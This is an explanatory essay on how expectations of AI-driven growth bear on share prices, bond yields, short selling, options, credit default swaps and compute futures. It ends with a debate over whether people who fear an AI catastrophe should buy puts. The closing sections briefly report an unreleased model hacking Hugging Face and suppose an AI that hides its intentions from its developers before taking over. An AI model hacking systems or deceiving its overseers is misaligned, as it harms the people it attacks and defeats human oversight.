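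When σ is 1, the discount rate rises as much as growth does, so share prices don't change. When σ is 1.5, people are more willing to postpone spending, so the discount rate rises by only two points. This is less than the increase in growth, so share prices quadruple.

Chow and colleagues state this condition backwards in their 2023 paper, writing that faster growth lowers share prices when σ is greater than 1. Their example, in which prices would fall strongly if σ were 0.1, has the right direction.

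Share prices are harder to predict from bond yields once risk is added back. If AI mainly raises the equity premium, as Wachter and Wachter estimate, it could lower share prices even if bond yields hardly moved.

### Estimates of σ

Most direct estimates of σ are below 1, which would make faster growth bad for share prices. *Measuring Intertemporal Substitution* (Havranek 2015) collected 2,735 estimates from 169 studies. Researchers had too often discarded estimates that were negative or statistically insignificant, which raised the average by about 0.5. Correcting for this gave an average of 0.3 to 0.4 in data on individuals who own assets, and zero in data on whole economies. Values above 0.8 did not fit most of the evidence.

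Researchers have since tried new methods of estimating σ. British mortgage rates jump when a loan exceeds certain fractions of a home's value, so some buyers cut their spending to borrow just less than the threshold. *Estimating the Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution Using Mortgage Notches* (Best, Cloyne and colleagues) used the number of such buyers to estimate a σ of about 0.1. *Subjective Intertemporal Substitution* (Crump, Eusepi and colleagues) got about 0.5 from a survey of American consumers' expectations. *Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution in the Euro Area* (Marencak and Nghiem, 2024) got 0.7 to 0.8 from a similar survey in the euro area.

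Economists who study asset prices nevertheless usually set σ above 1, partly because share prices tend to rise on good news about growth, which is hard to reproduce in a model with a lower σ. The regressions of Chow and colleagues, which compare interest rates with growth forecasts, imply a σ of about 1.9. All these estimates come from fairly ordinary conditions, and a household's response to a slightly cheaper mortgage is weak evidence about what it would do if it expected to be ten times richer.

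Whatever the true value of σ, it has to be the same for bonds and shares. Someone who argues that yields respond weakly to expected growth because σ is high should also expect a boom to raise share prices. If σ is 0.5, an expected boom would raise yields sharply and lower share prices, which does not fit the record share prices of October 2026.

### Booms that end

With σ at 1.5 and ρ at 2%, r − g reaches zero when permanent growth reaches 6%, and the formula breaks down. As growth approaches that level, small changes have large effects. Raising growth from 5% to 5.5%, for example, doubles the price-dividend ratio from 300 to 600. The table therefore shows the direction of the effect, not realistic prices.

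A boom that eventually ends can be much faster without making prices infinite. Suppose it leaves both dividends and investors' spending X times as large as they would otherwise have been. Each later dividend is X times as large, but a dollar of it is worth only X^(−1/σ) times as much to investors, because they are richer. The present value of the dividend therefore changes by a factor of

X × X^(−1/σ) = X^(1 − 1/σ)

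For a tenfold boom, this factor is 0.1 if σ is 0.5, 1 if σ is 1, and about 2.2 if σ is 1.5. Growth of 30% a year would take nine or ten years to produce such a boom, but for simplicity, suppose it happens all at once 15 years from now, with ordinary growth of 2% before and after. Investors who were certain of the boom would pay about half as much for shares today if σ were 0.5, and almost twice as much if σ were 1.5. If they gave it a 20% chance, the changes would be a fifth as large: a fall of 10% or a rise of 19%.

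### How much today's shareholders receive

So far, dividends have grown in line with the economy. But the fraction of national income that goes to today's shareholders could also change. The next table shows the present value of dividends paid after a tenfold boom, as a multiple of what they would be worth without the boom.

| σ | Shareholders' fraction halves | Fraction stays the same | Fraction doubles |
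|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.08 | 2.15 | 4.31 |

If σ is 1, share prices depend entirely on how workers and owners of capital divide the income from the boom, whatever its size. If σ is 0.5, the owners' fraction of income would have to rise tenfold to keep share prices from falling. That is impossible if they start with 40% and workers with 60%, because even taking all of the workers' income would multiply the owners' fraction by only 2.5.

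The table assumes that investors' own spending rises tenfold. If they instead lost their jobs to AI and became poorer, they would value later dividends more highly. Fear of this outcome can therefore raise the price of AI shares in Chen's model.

AI could increase the fraction of income that goes to capital by replacing workers with machines. Today's shareholders would benefit only if their companies owned the machines and could charge enough for what they produced, which competition might prevent. Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a fictional memo from June 2028, imagines this happening to the delivery company DoorDash. In the memo, AI makes it easy to launch rival apps, which attract drivers by passing on 90–95% of the delivery fee. Profit margins almost disappear, and the gains go to drivers and customers rather than DoorDash's shareholders.

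New companies can also take business from old ones. *Displacement Risk and Asset Returns* (Nicolae Gârleanu, Leonid Kogan and Stavros Panageas, 2012) models this effect. In the model, innovation makes the economy richer but reduces the profits of existing companies and the value of older workers' skills. Much of the gain goes to the founders of new companies, and today's investors cannot buy a stake in those companies in advance. An investor who owns every share on the market can therefore lose money from a technology that raises total output. Chen's model applies the same idea to a sudden improvement in AI.

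Most investors may also be unable to buy shares in some existing companies. Chow and colleagues warned in 2023 that, because OpenAI was private, no share index would reflect it if investors expected the company to develop transformative AI within a year. The problem is smaller now that Anthropic is listed. Its shares were among those that pulled the US market down on 24 November (Stan Choe, *Drops for Nvidia, Anthropic and other AI stocks drag the U.S. market*, Associated Press, 2026).

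A commenter on the appendix to Chow and colleagues' essay thought chip companies were a better guide than shares in general, because most of them are listed, private rivals would struggle to replace them, and they benefit when demand for computing power rises. The commenter suggested comparing their share prices with those of other companies. This is a good way to find out which companies investors expect to gain. It also removes much of the uncertainty about the discount rate, since a higher rate lowers both sets of prices, though more for companies whose profits lie further in the future.

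Shareholders also have to pay for the investment that produces growth. Suppose companies worth $100 sell $50 of new shares to build data centres, which earn only the return that investors require. The companies are worth $150 and their profits are higher, but the original shareholders' stake is still worth $100. They gain only if the data centres earn more than the required return.

In *Earnings Growth: The Two Percent Dilution* (2003), William Bernstein and Robert Arnott estimated that dividends per share grew roughly two percentage points a year more slowly than the economy in the twentieth century, because new companies and newly issued shares took part of the growth. In the formula, g should therefore be the growth of dividends per share. With σ at 1 and ρ at 2%, a permanent gap of two points would halve the price-dividend ratio from 50 to 25.

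Governments may also take some of the gains. Chow and colleagues consider it plausible that a government would try to nationalise a company that had developed transformative AI, to spread the benefits. Less drastic measures would also reduce dividends. Raising the US corporate tax rate from 21% to 50% would cut after-tax profits by 37%. In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin described the economist's ideal as taxing the people who gain from AI and sharing the money with everyone, but did not know how governments could do this in practice. AI companies could also limit their own profits. OpenAI had a cap on investors' returns in 2023 but removed it when it reorganised in 2025.

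Limits on AI development would affect profits too. Amodei called for a global slowdown in September 2026, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, supported the idea. On the next trading day, Nvidia fell 3.4%, and SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, fell 10.7% (Choe, 2026, *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*). But more companies in the S&P 500 rose than fell, and the index lost only 0.5%. Investors seem to have thought that a slowdown would hurt AI companies much more than others. Other news may also have affected share prices, since oil prices moved sharply that day and Altman had just said that OpenAI would probably delay its share sale.

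### Growth and shareholders' returns in the past

Fast-growing countries have not generally given shareholders higher returns. Jay Ritter's *Economic Growth and Equity Returns* (2005) compared 16 countries between 1900 and 2002 and found that those where output per person grew faster tended to have lower share returns after inflation, with a correlation of −0.37. His 2012 update, *Is Economic Growth Good for Investors?*, found correlations of −0.39 for 19 countries between 1900 and 2011 and −0.41 for 15 emerging markets between 1988 and 2011. With so few countries, none of these correlations is statistically significant at the 5% level. They are evidence against a strong positive relationship, but they do not show that growth harms shareholders.

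Ritter argued that a country can grow by saving more and putting more people to work, without raising the return on its existing capital. New technology raises profits permanently only if companies can keep rivals out, which is rare. Otherwise, most of the benefit goes to customers and workers. Investors may also have foreseen some of the growth and paid too much for shares.

These comparisons are an imperfect guide to an AI boom. The countries' long-run growth rates differed by a few percentage points at most. A single country can also borrow abroad, so its growth may raise its interest rate less than a worldwide boom would. And Ritter measured returns over decades, not how prices changed when investors first learned that growth would be faster, so shareholders could still gain a lot from news of an unexpected boom.

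In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi model a boom in which shares in a new technology rise and then fall, even though investors are rational and the technology succeeds. At first, only a few companies use the technology, and nobody knows how productive it will be. Most people's incomes would hardly change if it failed, so investors ask for little compensation for the risk and pay a high price for the chance of a great success.

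As the technology improves, the rest of the economy becomes more likely to adopt it, and people's incomes begin to depend on it. If it failed, investors would lose money on their shares while also losing money elsewhere. They therefore demand a higher equity premium, which can lower share prices even while profits are growing. Pástor and Veronesi found patterns consistent with this in American railway shares between 1830 and 1861 and in internet shares between 1992 and 2005.

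The rise and fall look like a bubble in hindsight because historians study mainly the technologies that the economy adopted. Investors in the model can't predict the peak because they don't yet know whether the economy will adopt the technology. If the model is right, a large fall in AI shares would not show that AI had failed or that investors had been foolish to buy them.

### The February 2026 sell-off

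Citrini's essay, dated 22 February 2026, presents a scenario, not a prediction, in which AI's success causes a stock market crash. Companies replace white-collar workers with AI, profits reach records, and the S&P 500 approaches 8,000 by October 2026. But the displaced workers spend less, so the companies that sell to them replace more workers to protect their profits. By June 2028, unemployment is 10.2% and the index has fallen 38%. Chip companies still report record revenues as the rest of the economy weakens.

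On Monday 23 February 2026, the S&P 500 fell 1.0% and the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 1.7% (Choe, 2026, *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs*). On Tuesday, the S&P 500 recovered nearly three-quarters of its loss (WTOP, 2026, *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday, 2/24/2026*). By Wednesday it had more than recovered, closing at 6,946, 0.5% above its level at the end of the previous week (Choe, 2026, *Reality of Nvidia earnings beat wipes out Monday's spooked stock swoon*).

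The essay was not the only possible cause of Monday's fall. President Trump had announced on Saturday that a new tariff on imports would be 15% instead of 10%. Choe's report discusses the tariffs and investors' fears about AI, but does not mention Citrini. It links the 9.8% fall of the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike to a new Anthropic tool that finds security flaws in software. For some time before the essay came out, investors had also been selling shares in companies that AI might replace. Bad weather contributed too, as airline shares fell after a snowstorm cancelled thousands of flights.

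Semafor's *Viral AI thought experiment drives tech sell-off* (2026) attributed the sell-off to the essay because the losses were concentrated in the industries it described. Financial shares, which suffer badly in the scenario, fell 3.3%, while consumer staples rose 1.5% and health shares 1.2%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower* (2026). Six of the 11 sectors in the S&P 500 rose, so investors were selling selectively.

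Trading volumes give less support to Semafor's explanation. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) compares companies exposed to AI agents with a control group around 24 February. Trading was roughly double its usual level in both the exposed service companies and the control group, so the unusual activity wasn't limited to companies that AI threatened. The economist Paul Krugman thought the essay may have played a role, but noted in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* that it is always hard to know why markets move on a particular day.

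A higher discount rate probably didn't cause that Monday's fall in share prices. If investors had marked shares down because they expected faster growth, the ten-year Treasury yield should have risen, but it fell from 4.08% to 4.03%. Investors were more likely worried that AI would take business from existing companies, or that tariffs or job losses would weaken the economy.

### Whether spending would collapse

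Economists mostly accepted that AI could ruin particular companies, but rejected the claim in Citrini's essay that this would make total spending collapse. The essay used the term "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in official statistics but never circulates through the economy. Brian Albrecht (2026), in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, replied that every dollar of output is somebody's income. If workers' share of national income fell from 56% to 46%, owners would receive the difference and either spend it or save it, and their savings would pay for investment. The essay's own scenario includes such investment, with companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

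That identity alone doesn't refute the essay, because it also holds in a recession. If owners try to save more than companies want to invest, output and income can both fall, unless lower interest rates or government spending make up the difference. The critics also need reasons to think spending would hold up.

Krugman argues that AI would make many goods cheaper, leaving people who did not lose income with more money to spend. Total spending could still fall if the people and companies that lost income were deeply in debt and had to cut their spending by more than everyone else increased theirs, but Krugman saw no evidence of this. The economist Tyler Cowen argues in Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) that rapid progress would create remarkable new things to buy, so people would not simply hold on to their money.

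The trading firm Citadel Securities raised a more practical objection, according to *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026). It argued that replacing white-collar workers on a large scale would require far more computing power, which would push up the price of computing until human workers were cheaper for some tasks. Citadel also noted that job advertisements for software engineers had risen 11% over the previous year. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *More on the economics of AGI* (2026), it said a lasting fall in demand would require, among other things, almost complete replacement of workers, very little new investment and no response from governments.

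The scenario could still do harm even if several of these conditions failed. The economics writer Noah Smith (2026) described two ways an AI boom might crash the economy, including a financial crisis caused by failing businesses, but thought neither very likely. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), a formal stress test of a similar scenario, found that wages in exposed occupations were already under pressure, although the wider feedback between job losses and financial trouble had not begun. It also attributed much of the danger to problems that predate AI, such as the large debts of companies that borrow from private lenders.

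Lichtenberg describes the "Engels' pause", a period in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries when British output per person grew while wages stagnated. Another such pause could be very good for shareholders, because the gains from growth would go to the owners of capital instead of workers.

Share prices could also fall without a collapse in spending, if most of the gains went to customers or to companies whose shares investors could not yet buy. The essay's critics gave good reasons to doubt the recession it describes, but they do not rule out this milder outcome.

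Bond yields have so far moved in the opposite direction from the essay's recession scenario. In that scenario, the ten-year Treasury yield falls from 4.3% to 3.2% over four months, starting in autumn 2026, as bond investors anticipate weaker spending. The actual yield was 5.08% on 3 December.

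## Why a forecast of rapid growth does not by itself justify a short position

A forecast that AI will make the economy grow very fast doesn't by itself justify shorting stocks, even though fast growth can lower share prices. A short seller also has to be right about who will receive the profits, how far discount rates will rise, what other investors already expect, and when they will change their minds.

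### From fast growth to falling prices

A share that pays a $4 dividend and has a price-dividend ratio of 25 costs $100. Suppose AI triples the dividend to $12, while a higher discount rate halves the ratio to 12.5. The share then costs $150, so anyone who shorted it at $100 has lost money even though the ratio has halved. With dividends tripled, the ratio would have to fall by more than two-thirds for a short seller to profit.

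A short seller who expects a boom must therefore also believe either that listed companies will get little of the extra income, perhaps because it goes to customers or new companies, or that discount rates will rise enough to outweigh the extra profits. The growth forecast alone does not imply either of these.

Even when a higher discount rate outweighs faster dividend growth, the fall in the share price is temporary. In the earlier example with σ at 0.5, the price-dividend ratio falls from 25 to 14.3 when expected growth rises to 5%, so a $100 share drops to about $57. The price then rises with dividends at 5% a year and returns to $100 after about 11.5 years.

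In that example, the short seller makes $43 from the initial fall and nothing afterwards. Once the price has fallen, shares and safe loans both return 12% a year, so interest on the sale proceeds only just covers the rising price and the dividends. Someone who went short the day after the fall would gain nothing, despite being right about growth. A small investor whose broker kept the interest would do worse. If they held the position until the price recovered, they would lose the $43 gain and would also have paid the share's lender about $57 in dividends.

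Other investors may already have made the same forecast. With σ at 0.5, for example, a 20% chance of a tenfold boom in 15 years lowers the price of a $100 share to about $90. A trader who agreed with the 20% would have no reason to short the share. A trader who put the chance at 40% would value the share at about $80, so the most this trader could expect to make from everyone else coming to agree is $10.

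Finally, the fall has to come soon enough for the short position to make money. Shares normally return more than cash, and a short seller pays the difference for as long as the position is open. If the difference is four percentage points a year, a 43% fall that comes after five years earns the short seller about $30 for every $100 of shares sold, after allowing for interest. If it comes after ten years, the gain is about $15, and after 14 years it is almost nothing.

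Shorting stocks on a forecast of rapid growth works as planned only if the growth should lower stock prices, other investors haven't foreseen it, and they notice in time. Someone certain of rapid growth might still give each of these conditions only a 50% chance of holding. If the conditions are independent, the trade then has a one-in-eight chance of working as planned. An ordinary recession could also make the trade profitable, but that profit would have nothing to do with the growth forecast.

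### What it costs to hold a short position

A trader who shorts $10,000 of an index fund leaves the proceeds of the sale with the broker, along with a deposit called margin. The trader owes the lender any dividends and a borrowing fee. The fee is usually small for a large index fund but can be high for a company that many people want to short. The lender can also ask for the shares back, which may force the trader to close the position at a bad time.

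US rules generally require a deposit of at least half the value of the shares sold. After that, the trader's own money in the account must stay above 30% of the shares' current value. A trader who deposits $5,000 has $15,000 in the account and owes shares worth $10,000. If the index rises by a little over 15%, the broker will demand more money, which is known as a margin call. If the trader can't pay, the broker buys back the shares and the loss becomes permanent.

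Suppose a trader shorts $10,000 of an index, which doubles and then falls to 30% below where it started. At the top, the trader has lost $10,000. If the trader has to close the position there, the loss is permanent, even if the trader correctly forecast that the index would end up 30% lower. Holding on would have required a deposit of $16,000, and the final profit would be only $3,000 before dividends and fees. If this took six years, the return would be less than 3% a year on the deposit.

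A share price can also do much more than double. Nvidia's rose roughly ninefold between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024, so a $10,000 short position opened at the start would have lost about $80,000, when the most it could have gained was $10,000.

Investors in inverse funds, which take the short position for them, can't lose more than they put in. But most of these funds aim to match the opposite of each day's return, which works badly when prices swing. If an index rises 10% one day and then falls back to where it began, an inverse fund loses 10% and then gains about 9.1%, leaving its investors down 1.8%.

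### Four ways the next two years could go

The right instrument depends on what the trader thinks will happen besides growth. Consider four scenarios over two years:

- In a shared boom, the share index rises 60% and AI shares rise 150%.
- In a boom captured by unlisted firms, the economy grows just as fast but the index falls 25%. AI shares end where they started, because gains at chip companies offset losses at listed AI developers.
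- In an AI disappointment, AI shares fall 60%. They are such a large part of the index that it falls 25%.
- In a financial crash, the index falls 45% and AI shares fall 55%.

Option prices depend heavily on volatility, a measure of how much a price tends to move in a year. Suppose volatility is 20% for the index and 50% for AI shares, the interest rate is 4.5% and the index pays dividends of 1%. Under the standard Black–Scholes formula, a two-year put that covers $100 of the index against falls of more than 10% then costs about $4. The same protection for AI shares costs about $17. A call option gives the right to buy at a fixed price. A two-year call on $100 of the index that pays if it rises by more than 10% costs about $10. In practice, puts against large falls in an index tend to cost more than the formula implies.

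The table shows the gain or loss on each position for every $100 of shares it covers. It leaves out interest, dividends and borrowing fees.

| Scenario | Index short | Index puts | Puts on AI shares | Index calls | AI shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared boom | −$60 | −$4 | −$17 | +$40 | +$150 |
| Boom captured by unlisted firms | +$25 | +$11 | −$17 | −$10 | $0 |
| AI disappointment | +$25 | +$11 | +$33 | −$10 | −$60 |
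| Financial crash | +$45 | +$31 | +$28 | −$10 | −$55 |

The index short makes money in three of the four scenarios, but only the first two involve rapid growth. An investor who was sure of a boom would need to see at least a 71% chance of unlisted firms capturing it to expect to break even on the short. The index put would need only a 27% chance, because it loses little if the boom is shared.

Puts on AI shares lose money in both booms. They suit someone who thinks AI will disappoint, or that investors have paid too much for it, which is nearly the opposite of expecting explosive growth. Calls suit someone who expects a shared boom but fears a crash. That person could keep most of their savings in cash, spend a little on calls, and lose only the premium if the boom never came.

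Option buyers do not face margin calls, but their options expire. A two-year put pays nothing if the crash comes in the third year. If the index stayed at about the same level, buying the $4 put every two years for ten years would cost $20 for every $100 covered, and longer delays would cost more.

Renewing a put has one advantage over a short position. In the earlier example, where the index doubles and then falls to 30% below its starting level, suppose the doubling takes two years. A put on $10,000 of the index costs $400 and expires worthless. The index holding is now worth $20,000, so a new put costs about $800 and pays out if the value falls below $18,000. If it falls to $7,000 before that put expires, the holder receives $11,000 and makes $9,800 after subtracting the cost of both puts, compared with $3,000 for the short seller. The put holder makes more because the second put covers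 losses below $18,000, while the short seller gains only from the fall below the original $10,000.

### When AI threatens a worker's income

A person whose job AI might take already risks losing income if AI succeeds. Shorting stocks can add to that risk, since the short position may lose money at the same time as the person's pay falls.

Suppose a worker earns $100,000 a year and has $200,000 in cash. Suppose also that either kind of boom would halve this worker's pay for five years, a loss of $250,000, while an AI disappointment would leave it unchanged. The table shows the combined effect on pay and savings, using the same price changes as before.

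| What the worker does | Shared boom | Boom captured by unlisted firms | AI disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything in cash | −$250,000 | −$250,000 | $0 |
| Puts $100,000 into an index fund | −$190,000 | −$275,000 | −$25,000 |
| Puts $100,000 into AI shares | −$100,000 | −$250,000 | −$60,000 |
| Shorts $100,000 of the index | −$310,000 | −$225,000 | +$25,000 |
| Buys index puts covering $100,000 | −$254,000 | −$239,000 | +$11,000 |

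The short adds to the worker's losses in a shared boom and makes money when AI disappoints and the worker's pay is safe, which is the opposite of what a hedge should do. AI shares replace $150,000 of the lost pay in a shared boom, but lose $60,000 if AI disappoints, when the worker still has a full salary. So for this worker, expecting AI to succeed is a reason to own more capital.

A short position makes more sense if unlisted firms capture the gains from the boom, because the worker's pay and the index then fall together. However, a $100,000 short position recovers only $25,000 of the $250,000 loss. The worker could instead combine $100,000 of AI shares with the index puts. The worker would then lose $104,000 in a shared boom, $239,000 if unlisted firms captured the gains, and $49,000 if AI disappointed.

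Owning AI shares is not a free hedge. If many workers bought the shares as a hedge, prices would already be high and average returns low, as in Chen's model. The worker must also be able to hold them through a 60% fall in price. Someone who might lose their job next year, or who has only a few months' expenses saved, may need the cash more than the hedge.

If AI disappoints, an employee of an AI company may lose their job and see their company shares collapse in the same month. Selling some of the shares or buying puts on them would reduce this risk. Even an employee who expects AI to transform the economy can therefore have good reason to buy protection against a fall in AI shares.

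### How investors bought protection in autumn 2026

Many investors bought protection that autumn, as borrowing costs rose and AI shares fell. The Jerusalem Post's *AI investors hedge against losses amid tech stock selloff* reports that on 30 October a sell-off in technology shares erased more than $1 trillion of market value and the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies that includes many technology firms, fell 3.4%. Stephen Solaka, of the investment firm Gateway, described strong demand from shareholders who had made so much on technology shares that they cared more about keeping their gains than adding to them. Such buyers can be optimistic about AI. "You don't need to be bearish to want some insurance," said Dave Olsen, president of the trading firm Jump Trading, as quoted in EconoTimes' *Investors Seek AI Hedges as Tech Stocks Fall*.

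Trading in puts on CoreWeave reached a record in October. The shares were trading at $55.16, and some of the contracts that attracted attention gave the right to sell them for $35 until 2028, EconoTimes reports. The shares would have to fall by about 37% before the puts were worth exercising, and further before the buyer recovered the premium. These puts would pay off if this one company collapsed, which an AI disappointment or a credit crisis could cause, but they would probably be worthless after a boom.

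#### Credit default swaps

Investors also bought credit default swaps on AI companies, making regular payments for insurance against a default. Trading in swaps on seven large technology companies averaged more than $9 billion a week in September, compared with less than $2 billion in July, according to Hedgeweek's *AI debt concerns fuel surge in credit default swap trading*. AI-related companies had raised about $466 billion of debt so far in 2026, compared with $101 billion in the same period of 2025, so there was much more debt to insure.

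Traders quote the price of a swap as a spread, in hundredths of a percentage point (basis points) of the insured debt per year. The spreads below come from Hedgeweek. The last column estimates the chance of default that would make each swap a fair bet, if bondholders recovered 40% of their money after a default:

chance of default within five years = 1 − e^(−5 × spread / 0.6)

| Company | Spread in October 2026 | Yearly cost of insuring $10 million | Implied chance of default within five years |
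|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 101 basis points | $101,000 | 8% |
| Meta | 108 basis points | $108,000 | 9% |
| SpaceX | 226 basis points | $226,000 | 17% |
| Oracle | 322 basis points | $322,000 | 24% |
| CoreWeave | 1,090 basis points | $1,090,000 | 60% |

CoreWeave's credit default swaps were so expensive that sellers wanted much of the payment upfront. Insuring $10 million of debt cost $1.82 million initially plus $125,000 a quarter, or $2.32 million in the first year. If CoreWeave defaulted at the end of that year and bondholders recovered 40%, the buyer would receive $6 million. If CoreWeave did not default within five years, the buyer would have paid $4.32 million and received nothing.

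The chances of default implied by credit default swap prices are probably higher than the actual chances. Sellers charge extra because defaults tend to happen when their other investments are also doing badly. Heavy demand for hedges can also raise prices. *2008年再现？* (赵, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expected more buying from banks that need to limit their exposure to AI companies, and such banks may buy protection even when it is expensive. According to *Why are credit default swaps unnerving AI investors?* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026), none of the companies whose swaps had recently become more expensive had defaulted or signalled that it might.

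But a buyer can profit without a default by selling the swap after the spread rises. Oracle's spread was 144 basis points at the start of the year. Someone who insured $10 million of its debt then would have paid about $115,000 by mid-October. The swap would have been worth roughly $600,000 by that point, because it locked in about four more years of protection at less than half the new price.

This is partly why stock investors, who would normally buy puts, turned to swaps. 赵 reports that Manish Kabra, a strategist at Société Générale, considered it extremely difficult and expensive to hedge the shares of the largest data-centre companies with puts. At the October price, two years of protection on $100 of Meta's debt cost about $2.16, compared with $17 for the put on AI shares in the example above.

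But the swap is cheaper because it insures against default, which is much less likely than a large fall in the share price. Meta's shares lost nearly two-thirds of their value in 2022, but the company was never close to default, so default insurance would have offset little of an investor's loss. Swaps on AI companies work best in a financial crash, or after a disappointment severe enough to make lenders doubt that the companies can repay their debts. They are also mainly for institutions, because a typical trade covers millions of dollars of debt.

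A boom could also cause some defaults. If rapid growth pushed interest rates far above today's, a company with large debts might be unable to refinance them, even if it had plenty of customers. This is a reason to worry more about CoreWeave than about Nvidia. It might justify a narrow bet against the most indebted companies, but it gives little support to shorting the whole market.

#### Contracts on the price of computing

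The newest kind of protection pays out when the price of computing power falls. Data-centre owners rent out graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run AI models, and lose income if rents drop. The exchange operator CME planned to launch futures on the rental prices of two Nvidia GPUs, the H100 and the B200, on 5 October (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*). A futures contract fixes a price today for a later date, and each of these would cover one month's rent for one chip (凤凰网, 2026, *AI算力开启金融化时代*). If a chip rented for $4 an hour, a contract would cover about $2,900 of rent, and an owner who had sold one would gain about $730 if the rent fell to $3.

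CME missed its launch date because it did not have regulatory approval (Campbell, *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*). The regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, was due to continue its review until 9 November (EconoTimes, *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures*). In late October, CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, still hoped for approval "sooner rather than later" (Basar, 2026, *CME on Track for Record Year*).

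In the meantime, companies arranged private deals. Jump Trading began offering contracts that let a company lock in a minimum rental price. In November, Hyperbolic bought the first customised option on B200 rents, which covered $5 million of its revenue, according to *Hyperbolic executes first customised OTC option to hedge Nvidia B200 GPU rental* (Bulusu, 2026). A private contract protects the buyer only if the seller can pay, and a seller that has also invested heavily in AI might fail in the same crash that the buyer wanted protection from.

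Rents could fall because customers lost interest in AI, because companies built too many data centres, or because newer chips did the same work more cheaply. In the last two cases, a data-centre owner might collect on the contract during an AI boom. Someone who expected a boom could take the other side and buy futures on computing, which would gain if demand for chips outran supply. Unlike an index fund, these futures could pay off even if unlisted companies earned most of the profits, since those companies would still need chips.

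## Whether people who fear an AI catastrophe should buy puts

Some people think AI has a serious chance of killing everyone. Tyler Cowen, who co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution, argues that these people should own investments that gain when share prices fall, and that their failure to do so suggests they don't quite believe what they say. They have replied in several ways since he first made this argument in October 2024.

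### Cowen's challenge

According to Cowen, when people who fear an AI catastrophe are asked whether they are short the market, many say that nobody can short the apocalypse. In *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument*, on Marginal Revolution, he answered that a trader can profit from signs of deterioration long before the end. The trader could short some markets, or buy options or other assets that gain when prices become more volatile, and send the profits to poor people in Somalia while there was still time.

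That month he also listed ten replies that he considered obviously wrong, in Marginal Revolution's *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024). They included the claims that nobody knows when the world will end, that money will be useless by then, and that the worriers had already made a lot of money on Nvidia. He suggested that the worriers keep buying puts with a small percentage of their wealth. This works only if stock prices fall once people recognise that doom might be coming, which could be well before it arrives.

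Cowen returned to the subject in August 2026, after an unreleased OpenAI model hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In Marginal Revolution's *Act like it is science* (2026), he asked worried people for a way to measure the extra cybersecurity costs from AI break-ins, a forecast of those costs, and a list of the assets they had shorted. He would short nothing himself, because he expects the costs to be low enough for shares to keep earning positive returns.

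His argument is strongest in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics*, from the same month. It recommends far out-of-the-money puts, which give the right to sell at a price far below today's. The buyer would spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on them and keep the rest of the portfolio in shares. This avoids the main dangers of a short position, because the puts can lose no more than their premiums and the shares still gain in a boom. Cowen himself is close to the view that investors should never bet against an asset overall.

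### Expecting a boom as well

A reply by the science writer Tom Chivers prompted that post. His median expectation is that AI will boost the economy enormously, which would make shorting a terrible idea. He also sees a small but real risk that AI kills everyone, which would make shorting pointless.

This is a good reason not to short the index, but a weaker reason not to add some puts to a portfolio of shares. Someone with $200,000 in an index fund that rises 60% in two years gains $120,000, and puts at $5,000 a year would use up only $10,000 of that. More importantly, Chivers argues that a put pays off in neither of the futures he describes. Cowen, however, thinks most of the bad scenarios include a period of great alarm and damage when people are still alive to sell their puts.

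Matthew Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, reports that people worried about AI safety have given him mostly bullish investment advice. They told him to buy Nvidia shares, which he did. Some recommend out-of-the-money calls on index funds, which pay only if the market rises sharply. They believe that AI will transform the economy and might then kill everyone, and Yglesias argues that the first belief matters much more to an investor. In financial terms, the opposite of their view is that AI is a bubble. He finds it "a little embarrassing" that their position is so hard to tell apart from optimism.

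Cowen had already dismissed long positions as easy bets, since someone who is completely wrong about AI can still earn a normal return on shares. That is a fair objection to Nvidia shares, which an optimist would also buy. But it doesn't apply to out-of-the-money calls, because their buyers lose the whole premium if the boom doesn't come. Buying those calls is evidence that someone is confident AI will be powerful, but not that they think it will be dangerous.

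A portfolio model in *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025), which reposts part of a November 2024 essay, also supports holding shares. The investor in the model chooses between a safe bond, an AI share and another share. A higher chance of doom makes future payments from all three less valuable, so the investor has no reason to swap shares for bonds and instead spends more today.

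In the model, the average return and volatility of shares stay the same over time. That rules out the crash Cowen has in mind, which comes before the catastrophe, so the result doesn't refute him. But it shows that a risk of sudden extinction is not in itself a reason to sell shares.

### Whether prices would fall in time

Other people reply that there will be no such crash because an AI capable of taking over would hide its intentions and would already control the world's infrastructure by the time anyone became worried. Cowen objects in Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026) that the people who make this argument are already worried. If they can see the danger now, other people, including investors, should start to see it too as cyberattacks and other incidents accumulate. In 2024, after many of the worriers at a conference in Berkeley insisted to him that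 the end would come as a complete surprise, he asked why anyone should hold a view today if another twenty years of evidence would persuade no additional investors.

However, people can have evidence of a danger without knowing when it will happen. Geologists can know that a fault will eventually cause a major earthquake but be unable to warn anyone the day before. Similarly, someone could believe that current training methods will produce an AI that successfully deceives its developers, and that more people will gradually come to agree. Cowen is right that agreement should spread if the evidence is good, but it might not spread far enough to crash the stock market.

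Fear alone would have to be very widespread to make shares fall by 70%. If investors came to believe there was a 30% chance that everyone would soon die, and nothing else changed, shares would lose about 30% of their value. They would fall less, or might not fall at all, if the same AI was raising companies' profits. A 70% fall would probably require panic or serious damage, such as attacks on banks and power grids.

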